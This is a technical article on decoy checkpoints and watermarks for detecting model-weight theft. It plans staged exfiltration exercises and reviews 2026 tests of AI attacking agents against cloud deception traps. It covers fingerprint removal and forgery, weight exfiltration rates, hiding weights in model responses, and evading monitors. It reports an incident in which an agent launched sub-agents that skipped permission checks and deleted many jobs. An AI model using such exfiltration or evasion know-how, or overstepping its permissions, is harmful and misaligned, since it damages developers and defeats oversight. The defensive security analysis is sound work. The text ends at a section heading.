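A thief could recognize a checkpoint filled with random noise by testing it on a page of ordinary text. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Brown and colleagues measured a loss of 3.28 for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (*e*<sup>3.28</sup> ≈ 27). When they started with random weights and trained them on a billion tokens, the loss was 6.07, equivalent to choosing among about 430 tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the briefly trained model scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, while the original scored 56.5%.

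Brief training therefore does little for a decoy, though it would not be expensive for a large developer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would then take 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about 2,000 hours on one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The result would probably still fail on the first page of text. Training on a trillion tokens would produce a much better model but cost a thousand times as much.

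A small, well-trained model would produce sensible text, but a thief expecting a leading model would soon notice that it was weaker. Brown and colleagues measured a loss of 2.55 for the larger Qwen2-7B, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens, so even moving from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters makes a clear difference.

A thief might detect a weak model without running it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues predicted MMLU scores from weights alone, with an average error of about two points across 499 open models. Their method averages the known scores of the three most similar models, so it can never predict a score above the highest of the three. It could help a thief reject a poor decoy, but not confirm that a file held a model better than any public one.

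Only a decoy that is itself a strong model would fool a thief for longer. The thief might identify an open-weight model by asking who made it, although further training could change the answer. One of the developer's retired models would have the developer's own style and would fool a thief who knew only that the files were valuable. The thief could also ask the stolen model and the developer's public service the same questions and compare the answers. *One Token Is Enough* reports an error rate of 7.3% for this kind of check with its full set of 40 questions. The method would not help with an unreleased model, because there would be no public service to compare it with.

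The retired model is therefore the most convincing of the unencrypted decoys and the riskiest to lose. A developer might try to make it harmless by damaging the weights, but a thief may be able to repair them. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, retrained it on a billion tokens, and recovered all but 1.6 percentage points of its MMLU score. Other kinds of damage might be harder to reverse than compression, but a developer would need to test that before planting the file.

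### How encryption changes the answer

Good encryption makes any file look like random bytes to someone without the key. A thief cannot compress encrypted weights, see their layout, measure their matrices or identify the models they were derived from. If the real checkpoints are encrypted, random bytes are therefore the best decoy and one of the easiest to make. A thief who has only the contents can do no better than guess which file is real, a property called perfect flatness in work on honeywords (decoy passwords). File size and signs of use can still expose the decoys.

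This works only if the thief sees the encrypted version. Many storage services decrypt a file automatically for any account with permission to read it. A thief using such an account would see the contents and could run all the earlier tests.

If the developer has destroyed the decoy's key, a thief who can list the encryption keys may notice that one checkpoint has none. It would be safer to leave an entry for the decoy in the system that issues keys, with the same permissions as the real one, and to raise an alarm when anyone requests the decoy's key. The decoy could then show some signs of use without setting off false alarms, because backup jobs can copy an encrypted file every night without its key. But serving machines would regularly request the real key, so a thief who could read the key system's records would see the difference.

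An encrypted decoy can contain either a copy of the real weights or junk data. Using the real weights and destroying the key is harmless only if no copy of the key survives and nobody ever breaks the encryption. Using junk avoids both risks, and a thief without the key could not tell the difference.

An encrypted decoy has no effect on a thief who takes the weights from a machine running the model. Brown and colleagues assume their attacker finds unencrypted weights there, since most serving machines must decrypt a model to use it. An exercise with an encrypted decoy can test the defences around storage, but controllers would need to put a decrypted decoy on a serving machine to test the defences against theft from it.

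Even for storage, a thief needs the key as well as the encrypted file. Controllers could create a separate key for the decoy, protect it the same way as the real key, and count the theft as complete only if the testers obtain both the decoy file and its key.

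## Watermarked checkpoints that identify a stolen copy

Comparing weights can expose a renamed open-weight model, and it can also help a developer recognise its own stolen weights, even if they aren't watermarked. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared the weight matrices of 150 pairs of models, 60 of them related, and classified every pair correctly. But this comparison can't distinguish between identical copies, so a developer that keeps the model in eight places needs a different watermark in each copy to tell which one was stolen.

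The developer can put the watermark in the weights or in the model's answers to secret questions. (Many researchers call such marks "fingerprints" and keep "watermark" for hidden patterns in the text a model writes.)

### A mark in the weights

In addition to their work on compressing stolen models, Brown and colleagues tested a "forensic watermark" that records when and where a copy was made. The watermark slightly changes randomly chosen weights in one layer.

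To store one bit, the owner gives each chosen weight a secret sign, plus or minus. For a 1, the owner adds a small amount γ to every weight with a plus and subtracts it from every weight with a minus. For a 0, the owner does the reverse. To read the bit later, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its secret sign and takes the average. In an unmarked layer the terms nearly cancel, leaving a random error of about σ/√*R*, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and *R* is the number of weights chosen. In a marked layer the average is close to +γ or −γ. Brown and colleagues set

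$$\gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

so the signal starts out six times as large as the typical error. The same weights carry all 640 bits of the mark, each with its own pattern of signs. If the owner chose a million weights, each would typically change by about 15% of σ.

The message takes 128 bits, and the other bits are padding and check bits for correcting errors. Brown and colleagues also worked out the direction in which further training would first push the chosen weights, and removed the part of the mark that lay in that direction. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one NVIDIA A100 chip with the model already loaded, so a developer could add a new mark to the weights every time a server loads them.

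The evidence that the mark lasts is much weaker. Brown and colleagues tested one layer of one unnamed model and assumed that other layers would behave similarly. After they trained the model on a further 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and the whole message was recovered. However, in their compression experiments, the thief retrains the model on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many. They did not test the mark against compression or deliberate removal, and report no measurement of its effect on the model's quality. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that marks in weights may weaken under compression or heavy retraining.

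The error-correcting code has 511 bits, including 64 check bits, so it can correct about seven errors, but an error rate of 3% would produce about 15. Either the usual error rate was well below 3%, or the decoder used the padding, whose values the owner already knows.

*Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) encodes the identifier in the order of the model's neurons, which barely affects quality. The owner needs both the recovered file and the original to read the identifier. *SEAL* (2025) stores up to 1,024 bits by tying them to facts the model knows, so a thief who tries to erase the mark should also damage that knowledge.

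### A mark in the answers

An owner can't read a mark in a stolen model's weights without the file. A lawsuit may not help, because a right to inspect a rival's weights would let people steal models by making false claims, as *iSeal* (2025) points out. But if the thief offers the model as a service, the owner can query it.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a fingerprint built from ten secret questions, which can be strings of random tokens or sensible but unusual sentences. A cryptographic hash function assigns each question a reply from a list of 256, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely". The owner trains the model to give those replies, and later claims a suspect model as a copy if it gives at least two of the ten.

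An unrelated model will sometimes match by luck. If it matches each question with probability *p*, independently of the others, the false-positive rate is

$$\Pr[\text{at least 2 of 10}] = 1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^{9}$$

Unmarked models in the tests gave the expected reply less than once in a thousand times. If the probability of that reply, *p*, is 0.001, the false accusation rate is about 4.5 in 100,000. An owner who checked 1,000 unrelated services would have about a 4% chance of wrongly accusing at least one. The rate depends heavily on *p*, and would be about 1 in 1,500 if unrelated models matched once in 256 times.

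Russinovich and colleagues tested four models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, changed by less than 1%, but one model's score on school mathematics fell by about 6%. Rounding the weights to eight bits weakened the marks by less than 2.5%. Most marks remained after further training on medical conversations, but the owner sometimes had to ask many more questions to be confident of two matches. Adding the marks took eight minutes to ten hours, compared with a tenth of a second for Brown's.

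### Removal and forgery

These tests mostly involved changes that an honest user might make. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) considered a thief who runs the stolen model as a service and knows how the marking method works, but not the secret questions. They attacked ten methods while keeping the service useful to ordinary customers. Every secret question failed to identify the model for eight of the methods, including Russinovich's, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports another attack that made the secret replies fail completely.

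An owner therefore can't conclude much when a suspect service fails the test. But the attacks by Nasery, Contente and colleagues act on the service's inputs and outputs, so an owner who recovered the file might still find the replies in it. This matters for exercises because the testers can hand the file back.

Someone can also forge a claim to another company's model. *SELF* (2025) explains that they can search for unusual inputs that make the model give a particular answer, then present those inputs as a secret mark. The hash in Russinovich's method should make this harder, because a claimant can't choose the replies freely. But that paper's security figure is for guessing all ten replies, and a claim needs only two. A false claimant could probably invent thousands of sets of questions and keep one that happened to match twice. An owner can guard against this by giving the questions to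 a third party before any theft, or by requiring more matches.

Exercise controllers can record every mark before they hand out the copies. They would still need to consider whether someone might alter a mark, for example to shift blame for a theft to another site.

### Eight locations and a three-bit identifier

Suppose a developer keeps copies of a checkpoint in eight locations. A three-bit watermark has eight possible values, so each copy can have its own. If testers bring back a file marked 101, it came from the location assigned that value.

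Because every combination of three bits belongs to some location, the controllers can't tell when a bit is wrong. If the testers compressed the file and this changed the last bit of 101, the controllers would read 100 and blame the wrong site. A simple remedy is to store each bit several times and take a majority vote. With three copies, location 101 becomes 111 000 111, which can still be read correctly if each group has no more than one wrong bit. If 3% of the bits are wrong, independently of each other, the chances are as follows.

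| Times each bit is stored | Total bits | Chance of naming the wrong location |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.08% |

Real schemes use more efficient codes. Luan and colleagues use a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code that can correct *E* wrong symbols if it adds at least 2*E* check symbols. A small Llama model has up to 33 places to store a symbol. If the identifier took three of them and the check symbols took the other 30, the owner could recover the identifier with as many as 15 symbols wrong.

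Extra bits also help the controllers recognise a file with no mark. The majority vote always produces a location, even for a file unrelated to the exercise. If the controllers instead gave each of the eight locations a random 20-bit number, an unmarked file would exactly match one of them only about once in 131,000 cases. Allowing for errors would raise that rate, so a practical identifier should be longer than 20 bits.

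A thief who steals copies from two locations is a harder problem, because any difference between the copies reveals part of the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that putting a different mark in each copy was not enough when the holders merged their models. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put each secret question into a random 24.3% of the copies, so that copies shared some questions. To identify a model, the owner asks it all the questions and, for every correct reply, gives a point to each copy that contains that question.

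With 2,048 questions, a stolen copy should score about 498 and any other copy about 121, because two copies share only some of their questions. If a thief has three copies and answers only when they agree, about 29 questions should still get the secret reply, giving each of the three a score of about 29 and an uninvolved copy about 7. In simulated three-copy attacks with more than 2,048 questions, the method nearly always identified at least one of the stolen copies. The method assumes that the service gives the secret reply when all the copies agree, which the later attacks on such services are designed to prevent.

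Even a perfectly preserved mark shows which copy was stolen but not how the thief got it. Someone could have moved the copy marked 101 to another site for legitimate reasons before the thief took it there, or the thief could have found it in a backup. The mark shows which route the thief used only if each copy stays where the controllers put it and can be taken from there by only one route. Brown's timestamp would help because, if a server marks the weights afresh each time it loads them, investigators can trace the mark to one machine and one period, then search that machine's logs.

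Marking each copy differently also creates some extra work for the defenders. Staff often check that a file is intact by comparing its checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, with a recorded value. Eight marked copies would have eight different checksums, and a thief who could read a list of the approved values would learn that the copies differed.

### A watermark raises no alarm

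*Let Them Steal* notes that watermarks help only after a model extraction attack has succeeded, and the same is true when someone steals the file. The mark does not alert anyone when a thief reads, copies or removes the checkpoint. If a red team takes a marked copy without anyone noticing, the exercise has shown that detection failed, even if the controllers can later use the mark to identify the copy's source within a minute.

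The watermark also doesn't help if the stolen copy never reappears. Running the model on an isolated network would block the alert from NVIDIA's canary and also keep the owner from inspecting the file or querying the model.

In 2024, an anonymous user posted Mistral's Miqu model online. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a watermarked version of an old model and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. The watermark didn't stop people from using the model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu quickly attracted attention and matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests.

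### A marked working model or a fake

A watermarked copy of the real model is convincing but dangerous to hand to testers. A fake filled with random numbers can work just as well for identifying a recovered file.

| | Marked working model | Fake filled with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces a thief who runs it | Yes | No |
| Harm if it leaks | About the same as the real model | Little or none |
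| Owner can identify a recovered file | Yes, if the mark survives | Yes, from the numbers themselves |
| Owner can identify it by asking questions | Yes, if it has secret replies and they survive | No |

A fake doesn't need a separate watermark, because the controllers can fill each location's copy with different random numbers and keep a record of them. If the testers return the file unchanged, the controllers only need to compare its checksum with their list. If the testers compressed the file so heavily that only the sign of each number was left, all the signs would match the right copy, but only about half would match any other. A few hundred signs would then be enough to identify the copy, provided the numbers were still in order.

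In most exercises, using a working model adds a serious risk, and the controllers learn little from it that they couldn't learn from a fake. The case for watermarking the real checkpoints is stronger, because those copies have to exist anyway and marking them doesn't create another one to steal. The developer can also test the watermarks without staging a theft. Staff could compress and retrain one of the eight copies inside the protected systems, then ask a colleague who doesn't know which copy they chose to identify from its watermark where it was stored.

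## Whether a decoy sets off the controls that guard real weights: Anthropic's published defences

A developer can use a watermark to identify which copy of the weights was stolen, but preventing theft depends on the controls around the weights. A decoy tests those controls only if the testers have to get past them to steal it. Anthropic has published a list of its controls that is specific enough to examine one by one.

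### The ten controls

The list appears in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic repeated it in an April update on the newer Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, the August edition has the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which. In the February and April versions, only two-party control had a redaction beside it. At least five other controls have therefore gained caveats since then, or had them all along. The answers below are based on the public descriptions, so the hidden caveats could change some of these answers.

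| Control | Would stealing a decoy test it? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Yes, if testers send the file out | A decoy on the same network, with a realistic size after compression |
| Second person's approval for access | Yes, if the same rule covers the decoy | The same permissions and approvers, and a plausible reason to want the file |
| Only approved software on employees' devices | Not by itself | Testers who start on an employee's laptop |
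| Hardware security keys for logging in | Not by itself | Testers who start without a working login |
| Only approved devices can log in | Not by itself | Testers who try a device of their own |
| No writing of weights to outside storage | Yes, if the rule treats the decoy as weights | The same storage, and any label the rule looks for |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Yes, if the theft takes more than an hour | The same accounts and a large file |
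| Barriers between parts of the network | Yes, if testers start in a less sensitive part | A decoy in the same part as the real weights |
| Central logging with anomaly alerts | Partly | The same logs and alert rules, and no label that marks a test |
| Refusal of requests from unapproved network locations | Yes, if testers use stolen credentials from outside | The same access policy |

For several controls, the testers' starting point matters more than the decoy. Hardware keys, device approval and software approval make it hard for an intruder to get a foothold. If the controllers save time by giving the testers a working laptop and login, the exercise doesn't test the hardware keys or device approval, however faithful the decoy is. Software approval covers employees' devices, so an intruder who gets straight onto a server may never encounter it.

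Two-party control depends on people's judgement as well as permissions. Anthropic explained in 2025 that an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An approver can easily refuse a request for a decoy that belongs to no known project, or grant it after hearing that the file is fake. The decoy therefore needs some history, such as an entry in the list of past training runs. Testers may also try to take over an approved user's session. This requires someone to have a current approval for the decoy, so one of the controllers would have to request access occasionally for a routine reason.

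The storage rule is harder to test because Anthropic does not say how the rule identifies weights. If it stops protected machines from writing anything to outside storage, any file will test it. If it blocks only labelled files, an unlabelled decoy will pass through, and the testers will report a flaw that doesn't affect properly labelled weights. But a labelled decoy can't show what would happen to a real checkpoint that someone forgot to label. The controllers could test both cases with two small files, one labelled and one not.

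Anthropic mentioned encryption among its network protections in 2025, but it isn't one of the ten controls. The decoy's encryption key should be as hard to get as the key to the real weights.

Some controls can be tested with less effort than a staged theft requires. When engineers change Anthropic's infrastructure, automatic checks confirm that the change has not broken a security rule, for example that two machines barred from exchanging traffic still can't. These checks can run every time the code changes, while a full exercise might happen once a year. The exercise is still worth running because testers may find a way around the barrier that nobody thought to write a check for.

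### Putting a decoy within reach

An intruder in a cloud system advances largely by collecting permissions. One account may be able to read a data store, or take on a role that can read another, and several such steps may lead to the weights. For a fair test, the same steps should lead to the decoy. The simplest way to arrange this is to copy the real checkpoint's access policy, so that the same accounts and roles can read both files. If the controllers instead create a special account for the decoy, they add a new route and the exercise tests only that route.

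If a decoy has the same permissions as the real weights, testers who can take the decoy can also take the real weights, which is the risk the decoy was supposed to remove.

A contract can forbid the testers to open anything but the decoy, and professionals will probably comply, but they could still make a mistake. The controllers can add a rule that blocks the testers from the real checkpoint. This works well for an account created for the exercise, but if the testers take over an employee's account, the rule either fails to block them or stops the employee from working.

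A safer option is a replica of the weight store, built from the same configuration files but containing only decoys. However, staff may have granted exceptions in the real store for urgent jobs and never withdrawn them. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still under way. The replica would probably lack some of those exceptions, so an exercise there could miss weaknesses that an intruder could use.

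Starting with a twin therefore makes sense, because it can expose design faults at little risk. Once the developer has fixed those, the controllers can put a decoy in the real store while someone who can cut the testers off immediately watches every read of the real checkpoints.

The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues are the hardest case. Only tested and signed code may run inside them, so the controllers can't give a tester an ordinary account that reads the decoy. To reach it, a tester would have to get malicious code through review and signing. Most of that exercise would take place outside the enclave, among the people who write and check the code, and the decoy would only be the file the malicious code tries to read at the end.

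The controllers could also assume that malicious code has already got in and measure how much it could send out. Instead of a fake checkpoint, they can use a signed test program that sends random numbers through the outgoing link as fast as the link allows. If 10 kilobits a second get through, a 2 TB model would take about 51 years to leave, and a version one-hundredth the size would take about six months. The test covers only that link, so it doesn't rule out someone carrying a storage drive out of the building.

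### How long a theft takes

Anthropic says its egress limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. In its 2025 account, it called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic has not published the limits, so the figures below are illustrative.

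A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. The time needed to send it is

$$T = \frac{8S}{cR}$$

where *S* is the size in bytes, *R* is the speed in bits per second and *c* is the factor by which the thief compresses the file. Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times for thieves who are stealing weights. At 100 megabits a second, the times are as follows.

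| What leaves the network | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A small canary file | 10 MB | 0.8 seconds |
| The full model | 2 TB | 44 hours |
| The model compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 2.8 hours |
| The model compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 27 minutes |

The canary file can be copied out in under a second, so its escape barely tests the egress limit. A full-size decoy can make the limit look more effective than it is. If the decoy contains random or encrypted data, the testers can't compress it and need the whole 44 hours to extract it. Security staff who take a day to respond would catch them well before they finished, but a thief with a well-compressed copy of the real model could have finished before anyone opened the alert.

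The controllers can correct for this by keeping the decoy at 2 TB and requiring the testers to read all of it, as a thief would have to before compressing it, but counting the theft as complete once any 20 GB has left the network. This still leaves out the compression, which takes computing power and would have to happen on the developer's machines. To cover that step, the testers could run a demanding but meaningless program on the same machines and see whether anyone asks about it.

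Compression also weakens hourly re-authentication. The session would expire 44 times during a 44-hour transfer but only twice during a 2.8-hour one, and a 27-minute transfer could finish within a single session. Anthropic does not say whether an expired session interrupts a copy that is already running. Testers could find out by using a decoy large enough to take more than an hour to copy.

A developer can also use the formula to choose a bandwidth limit. Stealing an uncompressed 2 TB model would take 30 days if outgoing traffic were limited to about 6.2 megabits a second. If the thief compressed the model by a factor of 100, the same delay would require a limit of about 62 kilobits a second, and few working systems could run with that limit on all their traffic.

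Transfer time also depends on whether the limit applies to each machine or to all of them together. If each machine may send 100 megabits a second and the testers control ten, the transfer times in the table fall to a tenth. The testers should try splitting the file among several machines, since a single stream would not reveal this weakness.

### Routes that a stored file never tests

An intruder who controls a serving machine can copy the decrypted weights from its memory without opening anything in the weight store. The machine already has permission to use the weights, so the intruder may not need a second person's approval. A decoy in the store would not trigger an alert because the intruder would not touch it.

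*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) examines another threat, in which an intruder on a serving machine hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary responses. The developer can't just block this traffic, because the responses have to reach customers. If a service sends out 100 GB of text a day and an intruder can use 1% of it for hidden data, the intruder could send out a 20 GB compressed copy of the model in 20 days. The full 2 TB of weights would take about five and a half years.

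Weights may also be stored in several companies' data centres. In February, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. Each service presumably needs the weights close to the machines that run the model. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls, but a decoy in Anthropic's own store can't show whether they do. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

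To test theft from memory, the controllers could load a decoy onto a machine with the same software, network position and monitoring as the real serving machines, and send it artificial requests so that it looks busy. The testers would then try to copy the decoy's weights from memory. If the controllers loaded the decoy through the normal deployment process, the testers could also try to intercept it, or its key, on the way.

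A file of random numbers is good enough for the memory test, because it fills the same space as the real weights and takes just as long to copy. A test of hidden data in responses needs a working model, because random weights would produce gibberish, and any software that checks responses for oddities would react to that instead of the theft. An open-weight model is the obvious harmless choice. It should produce text at about the same rate as the real model, since this determines how much data an intruder could hide in a day.

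Serving a decoy is expensive. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the developer can't use them for paying work during the exercise. A smaller model would cost less but would make stealing the real weights look faster than it would be. Engineers also have to keep customers' requests away from the decoy, and a tester who reads the configuration might recognise the decoy from the special routing rule this requires.

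### Keeping the decoy's alert from the defenders

Suppose a decoy has its own alert, which sounds whenever anyone reads the file, and security staff cut the testers off five minutes after they start copying it. This doesn't show that the developer could stop a theft of the real checkpoint in five minutes. The real checkpoint has no such alert, because serving machines and researchers read it all day. A thief copying it would face only the ordinary alarms, and nobody knows when those would sound.

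The remedy is to send the decoy's alert only to the exercise controllers. The security staff then see what they would see in a real theft, such as an unusual login, a strange request for access or a rise in outgoing traffic. The decoy's alert records when the copying began, and the controllers compare that time with the times of the first ordinary alert and the first action by staff.

Anthropic collects its security logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies. If the decoy's alert leaves an entry in those logs, the automated search may flag it, or an analyst may notice that the file has an alert rule no other checkpoint has. The controllers therefore need to hide both the alert and its rule from the staff's normal view. Reads of the decoy should still appear in the ordinary logs, as reads of a real checkpoint do.

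A hidden alert creates a risk because a real intruder might find the decoy during the exercise. The testers should therefore keep the controllers informed of what they are doing. If the alert sounds and the testers did not trigger it, the controllers must call the security team immediately and stop the exercise. At least one controller has to be available at all hours, or the developer would be worse off than with an ordinary canary file.

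Anthropic has used planted cases to test a different control, the system that monitors its own AI agents for dangerous behaviour. It mixed five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of the system picked out four. With only five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The approach suits decoy weights well because the planted transcripts went through the same filters as ordinary traffic. But the test covered only one stage, and Anthropic says it did not test the whole system with transcripts written to evade it. In a decoy exercise, the testers can try to evade every stage, from the first login to the final data transfer.

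The choice of account also affects what the staff can see. ai.rud.is describes an incident from the August report in which an employee, whose AI use Anthropic did not log, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Copying a file removes nothing, so the same gap in monitoring could hide a theft for much longer. Testers who use only well-monitored accounts would miss such a gap, so the controllers should let them try at least one account exempt from monitoring.

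### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose a developer with a 2 TB model wants to know whether a criminal group could steal it, and has already fixed the faults it found with a twin store. Four people act as controllers: the head of security, an engineer from the weight store, an engineer who runs the alert system and a lawyer. Nobody else, including the staff who answer alerts and approve access, learns of the exercise until it ends.

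The store engineer places a 2 TB file of encrypted junk among the old training snapshots, named in the usual pattern. The file has a copy of the real checkpoint's access policy and its own key under the same rules. The engineer occasionally requests access to it, so the testers sometimes have an approved session to hijack. The testers know the file's name and that it is a substitute. They are not allowed to open any other checkpoint, and the engineer watches for attempts and can cut them off.

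For the first two days, the testers have an employee's stolen password and session token (the temporary credential a system issues after a login), and must use their own computer. This tests the hardware keys, the device check and the rule against requests from unapproved locations. The controllers then give them that employee's laptop, and they use it to try to run their own software, enter the sensitive part of the network and get approval to read the decoy. If they haven't succeeded after two weeks, the controllers give them an approved session and the decoy's key, and record this. Without this help, one strong control at the start would leave all the later ones untested.

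Next, the testers read the whole decoy and, as quietly as they can, send 20 GB of it to an outside server the developer owns. If nobody has stopped them after a week, they send the full 2 TB as fast as possible. The quiet attempt comes first because a noisy one would alert the staff. In the final week, they try to copy an open-weight model from the memory of a serving machine.

Stopping the fast copy partway does not show that the defenders would have stopped the theft of a compressed model. Suppose the copy begins at 2:00 at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary alert sounds at 5:30 and staff block the transfer at 5:50. The testers have about 172 GB, less than 9% of the file. A model compressed 16 times is only 125 GB, so at that speed it would have been fully copied by 4:47, before the alert.

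| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The stolen password and token don't work from outside | The login and location rules stopped this attempt | Whether malicious software on an approved laptop would get further |
| An approver refuses the testers' request | This approver questioned this reason | Whether a better story or a hijacked session would work |
| Testers reach the decoy without help | They could probably have reached the real weights in the same store | Whether they could have got those weights out |
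| Testers reach it only with the controllers' help | How the later controls perform once someone has access | That a criminal group could get that access |
| 20 GB leaves and no ordinary alert sounds | A heavily compressed model could leave unnoticed at that speed | That a thief could compress the model without anyone noticing |
| Staff stop the quiet copy before 20 GB has left | They responded fast enough to this attempt | Whether they would notice a copy spread over a year |
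| Only the decoy's own alert sounds | The file would make a useful alarm | Any ability to detect theft of the real weights |
| Testers copy the served model from memory | Protecting the weight store is not enough | Whether other providers' machines have the same weakness |

The meaning of a successful break-in also depends on how the testers got in. Anthropic's protections are not meant to withstand state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, or insiders who can access systems that process the weights. The company says no frontier developer currently meets that standard, ai.rud.is reports. If testers get in only by finding a new flaw, the developer has learned about a real danger, but its defences against ordinary criminals may still be sound. The approved session raises a similar problem because it puts the testers in the position of a sophisticated insider.

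When the exercise ends, the controllers can delete the decoy or keep it as an alarm. If they keep it, they should move it to a place that routine jobs don't read and redirect its alert to the security team.

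## AI agents as attackers: tests with planted traps in 2026

A red team that tries to steal a decoy checkpoint may now consist partly of AI agents, which are language models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Real intruders also use agents, and could be running the same software as a developer's testers. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, cites an espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, an agent carried out 80–90% of the attack. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a Microsoft report on a state-backed campaign that used ARTEX, an AI system for penetration testing.

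Agents may judge decoys differently than people do. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud systems, points out that an agent can read far more data than a person, so it could notice a decoy that doesn't match the systems around it or that nobody has opened for six months. Several groups tested agents against decoys in 2026, but they used passwords, cloud resources and websites as bait, not model weights.

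### Tracebit's cloud experiments

Tracebit runs its tests in a mock company account on Amazon's cloud, where agents start with few permissions and try to gain more. *AI Agents vs. Canaries* (Brucato, 2026) describes 951 runs with ten models. Agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator permissions. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a decoy had alerted the defenders first, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

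Brucato also reports that telling a model there might be deception could greatly reduce full compromise. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) calls the work a replication of the Tularosa study, which gave human professionals a similar warning. hrbrmstr also mentions a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. If controllers tell an AI red team about decoys, they may change the result, as they would with people.

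In July, Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) described a trap aimed only at AI. The company planted a decoy password entry containing a short text on a subject that triggers a model's safety rules and stops it from continuing. Text about dangerous biology worked on the leading Western models, and text about sensitive Chinese politics worked on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of agents that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that such triggers won't work in the long term, because real attackers will almost certainly use models without those rules.

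Tracebit reports that no run in July completed an attack without setting off the decoy's alert. But only 15% of the runs with the trap completed any attack, so if half of the 152 runs had the trap, the finding covers about 11 runs. The agents also had instructions to explore the whole account and have as much impact as possible without destroying anything. An agent that does this will very likely read a decoy, but a thief who goes straight to the weights may not.

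The largest test of traps came in October, when Tracebit tried nine traps on seven models for *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). It tested the traps first one at a time and then all together, in 773 runs of up to two hours each. One trap drew agents into cracking encrypted files, and another was a recovery service that kept them waiting. An agent succeeded if it reached at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining extra permissions.

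| Models | Runs reaching an objective, no added traps | With all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Astra, Opus and GLM | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |
| All seven | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

The account already contained ordinary decoys before Tracebit added the nine traps, so the fall from 70 to 13 measures what the traps added to those decoys. The ordinary decoys may have warned the defenders, but they hardly ever stopped an agent. A diagram on Tracebit's page labels the 70 of 71 figure "without deception" and shows no alert, which contradicts the company's description of its method.

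One trap, a fake penetration test report that labelled real targets as canaries, had nearly the full effect by itself on four of the models. With only this report added, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched.

A developer could copy the idea by leaving a note that calls the real checkpoint a trap, though its own staff would need to know the note was false. But in an exercise, an old test plan that happened to mention decoys might turn agents away from their target, and the controllers would then wrongly credit the defences.

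Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM. With so few runs, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The traps lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81 and raised its average model bill from $5.55 to $21.77. Those increases wouldn't deter a spy agency, and Tracebit concedes that some attackers have plenty of time and money.

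The delay is useful if someone responds to the alerts. After five minutes, none of the 70 runs with all the traps had reached an objective, compared with 41 of the 71 without them.

Tracebit has an obvious interest in these results and admits to being "naturally biased", but it excluded refusals and technical failures instead of counting them as successes for the traps.

### Models that name a trap and attack it anyway

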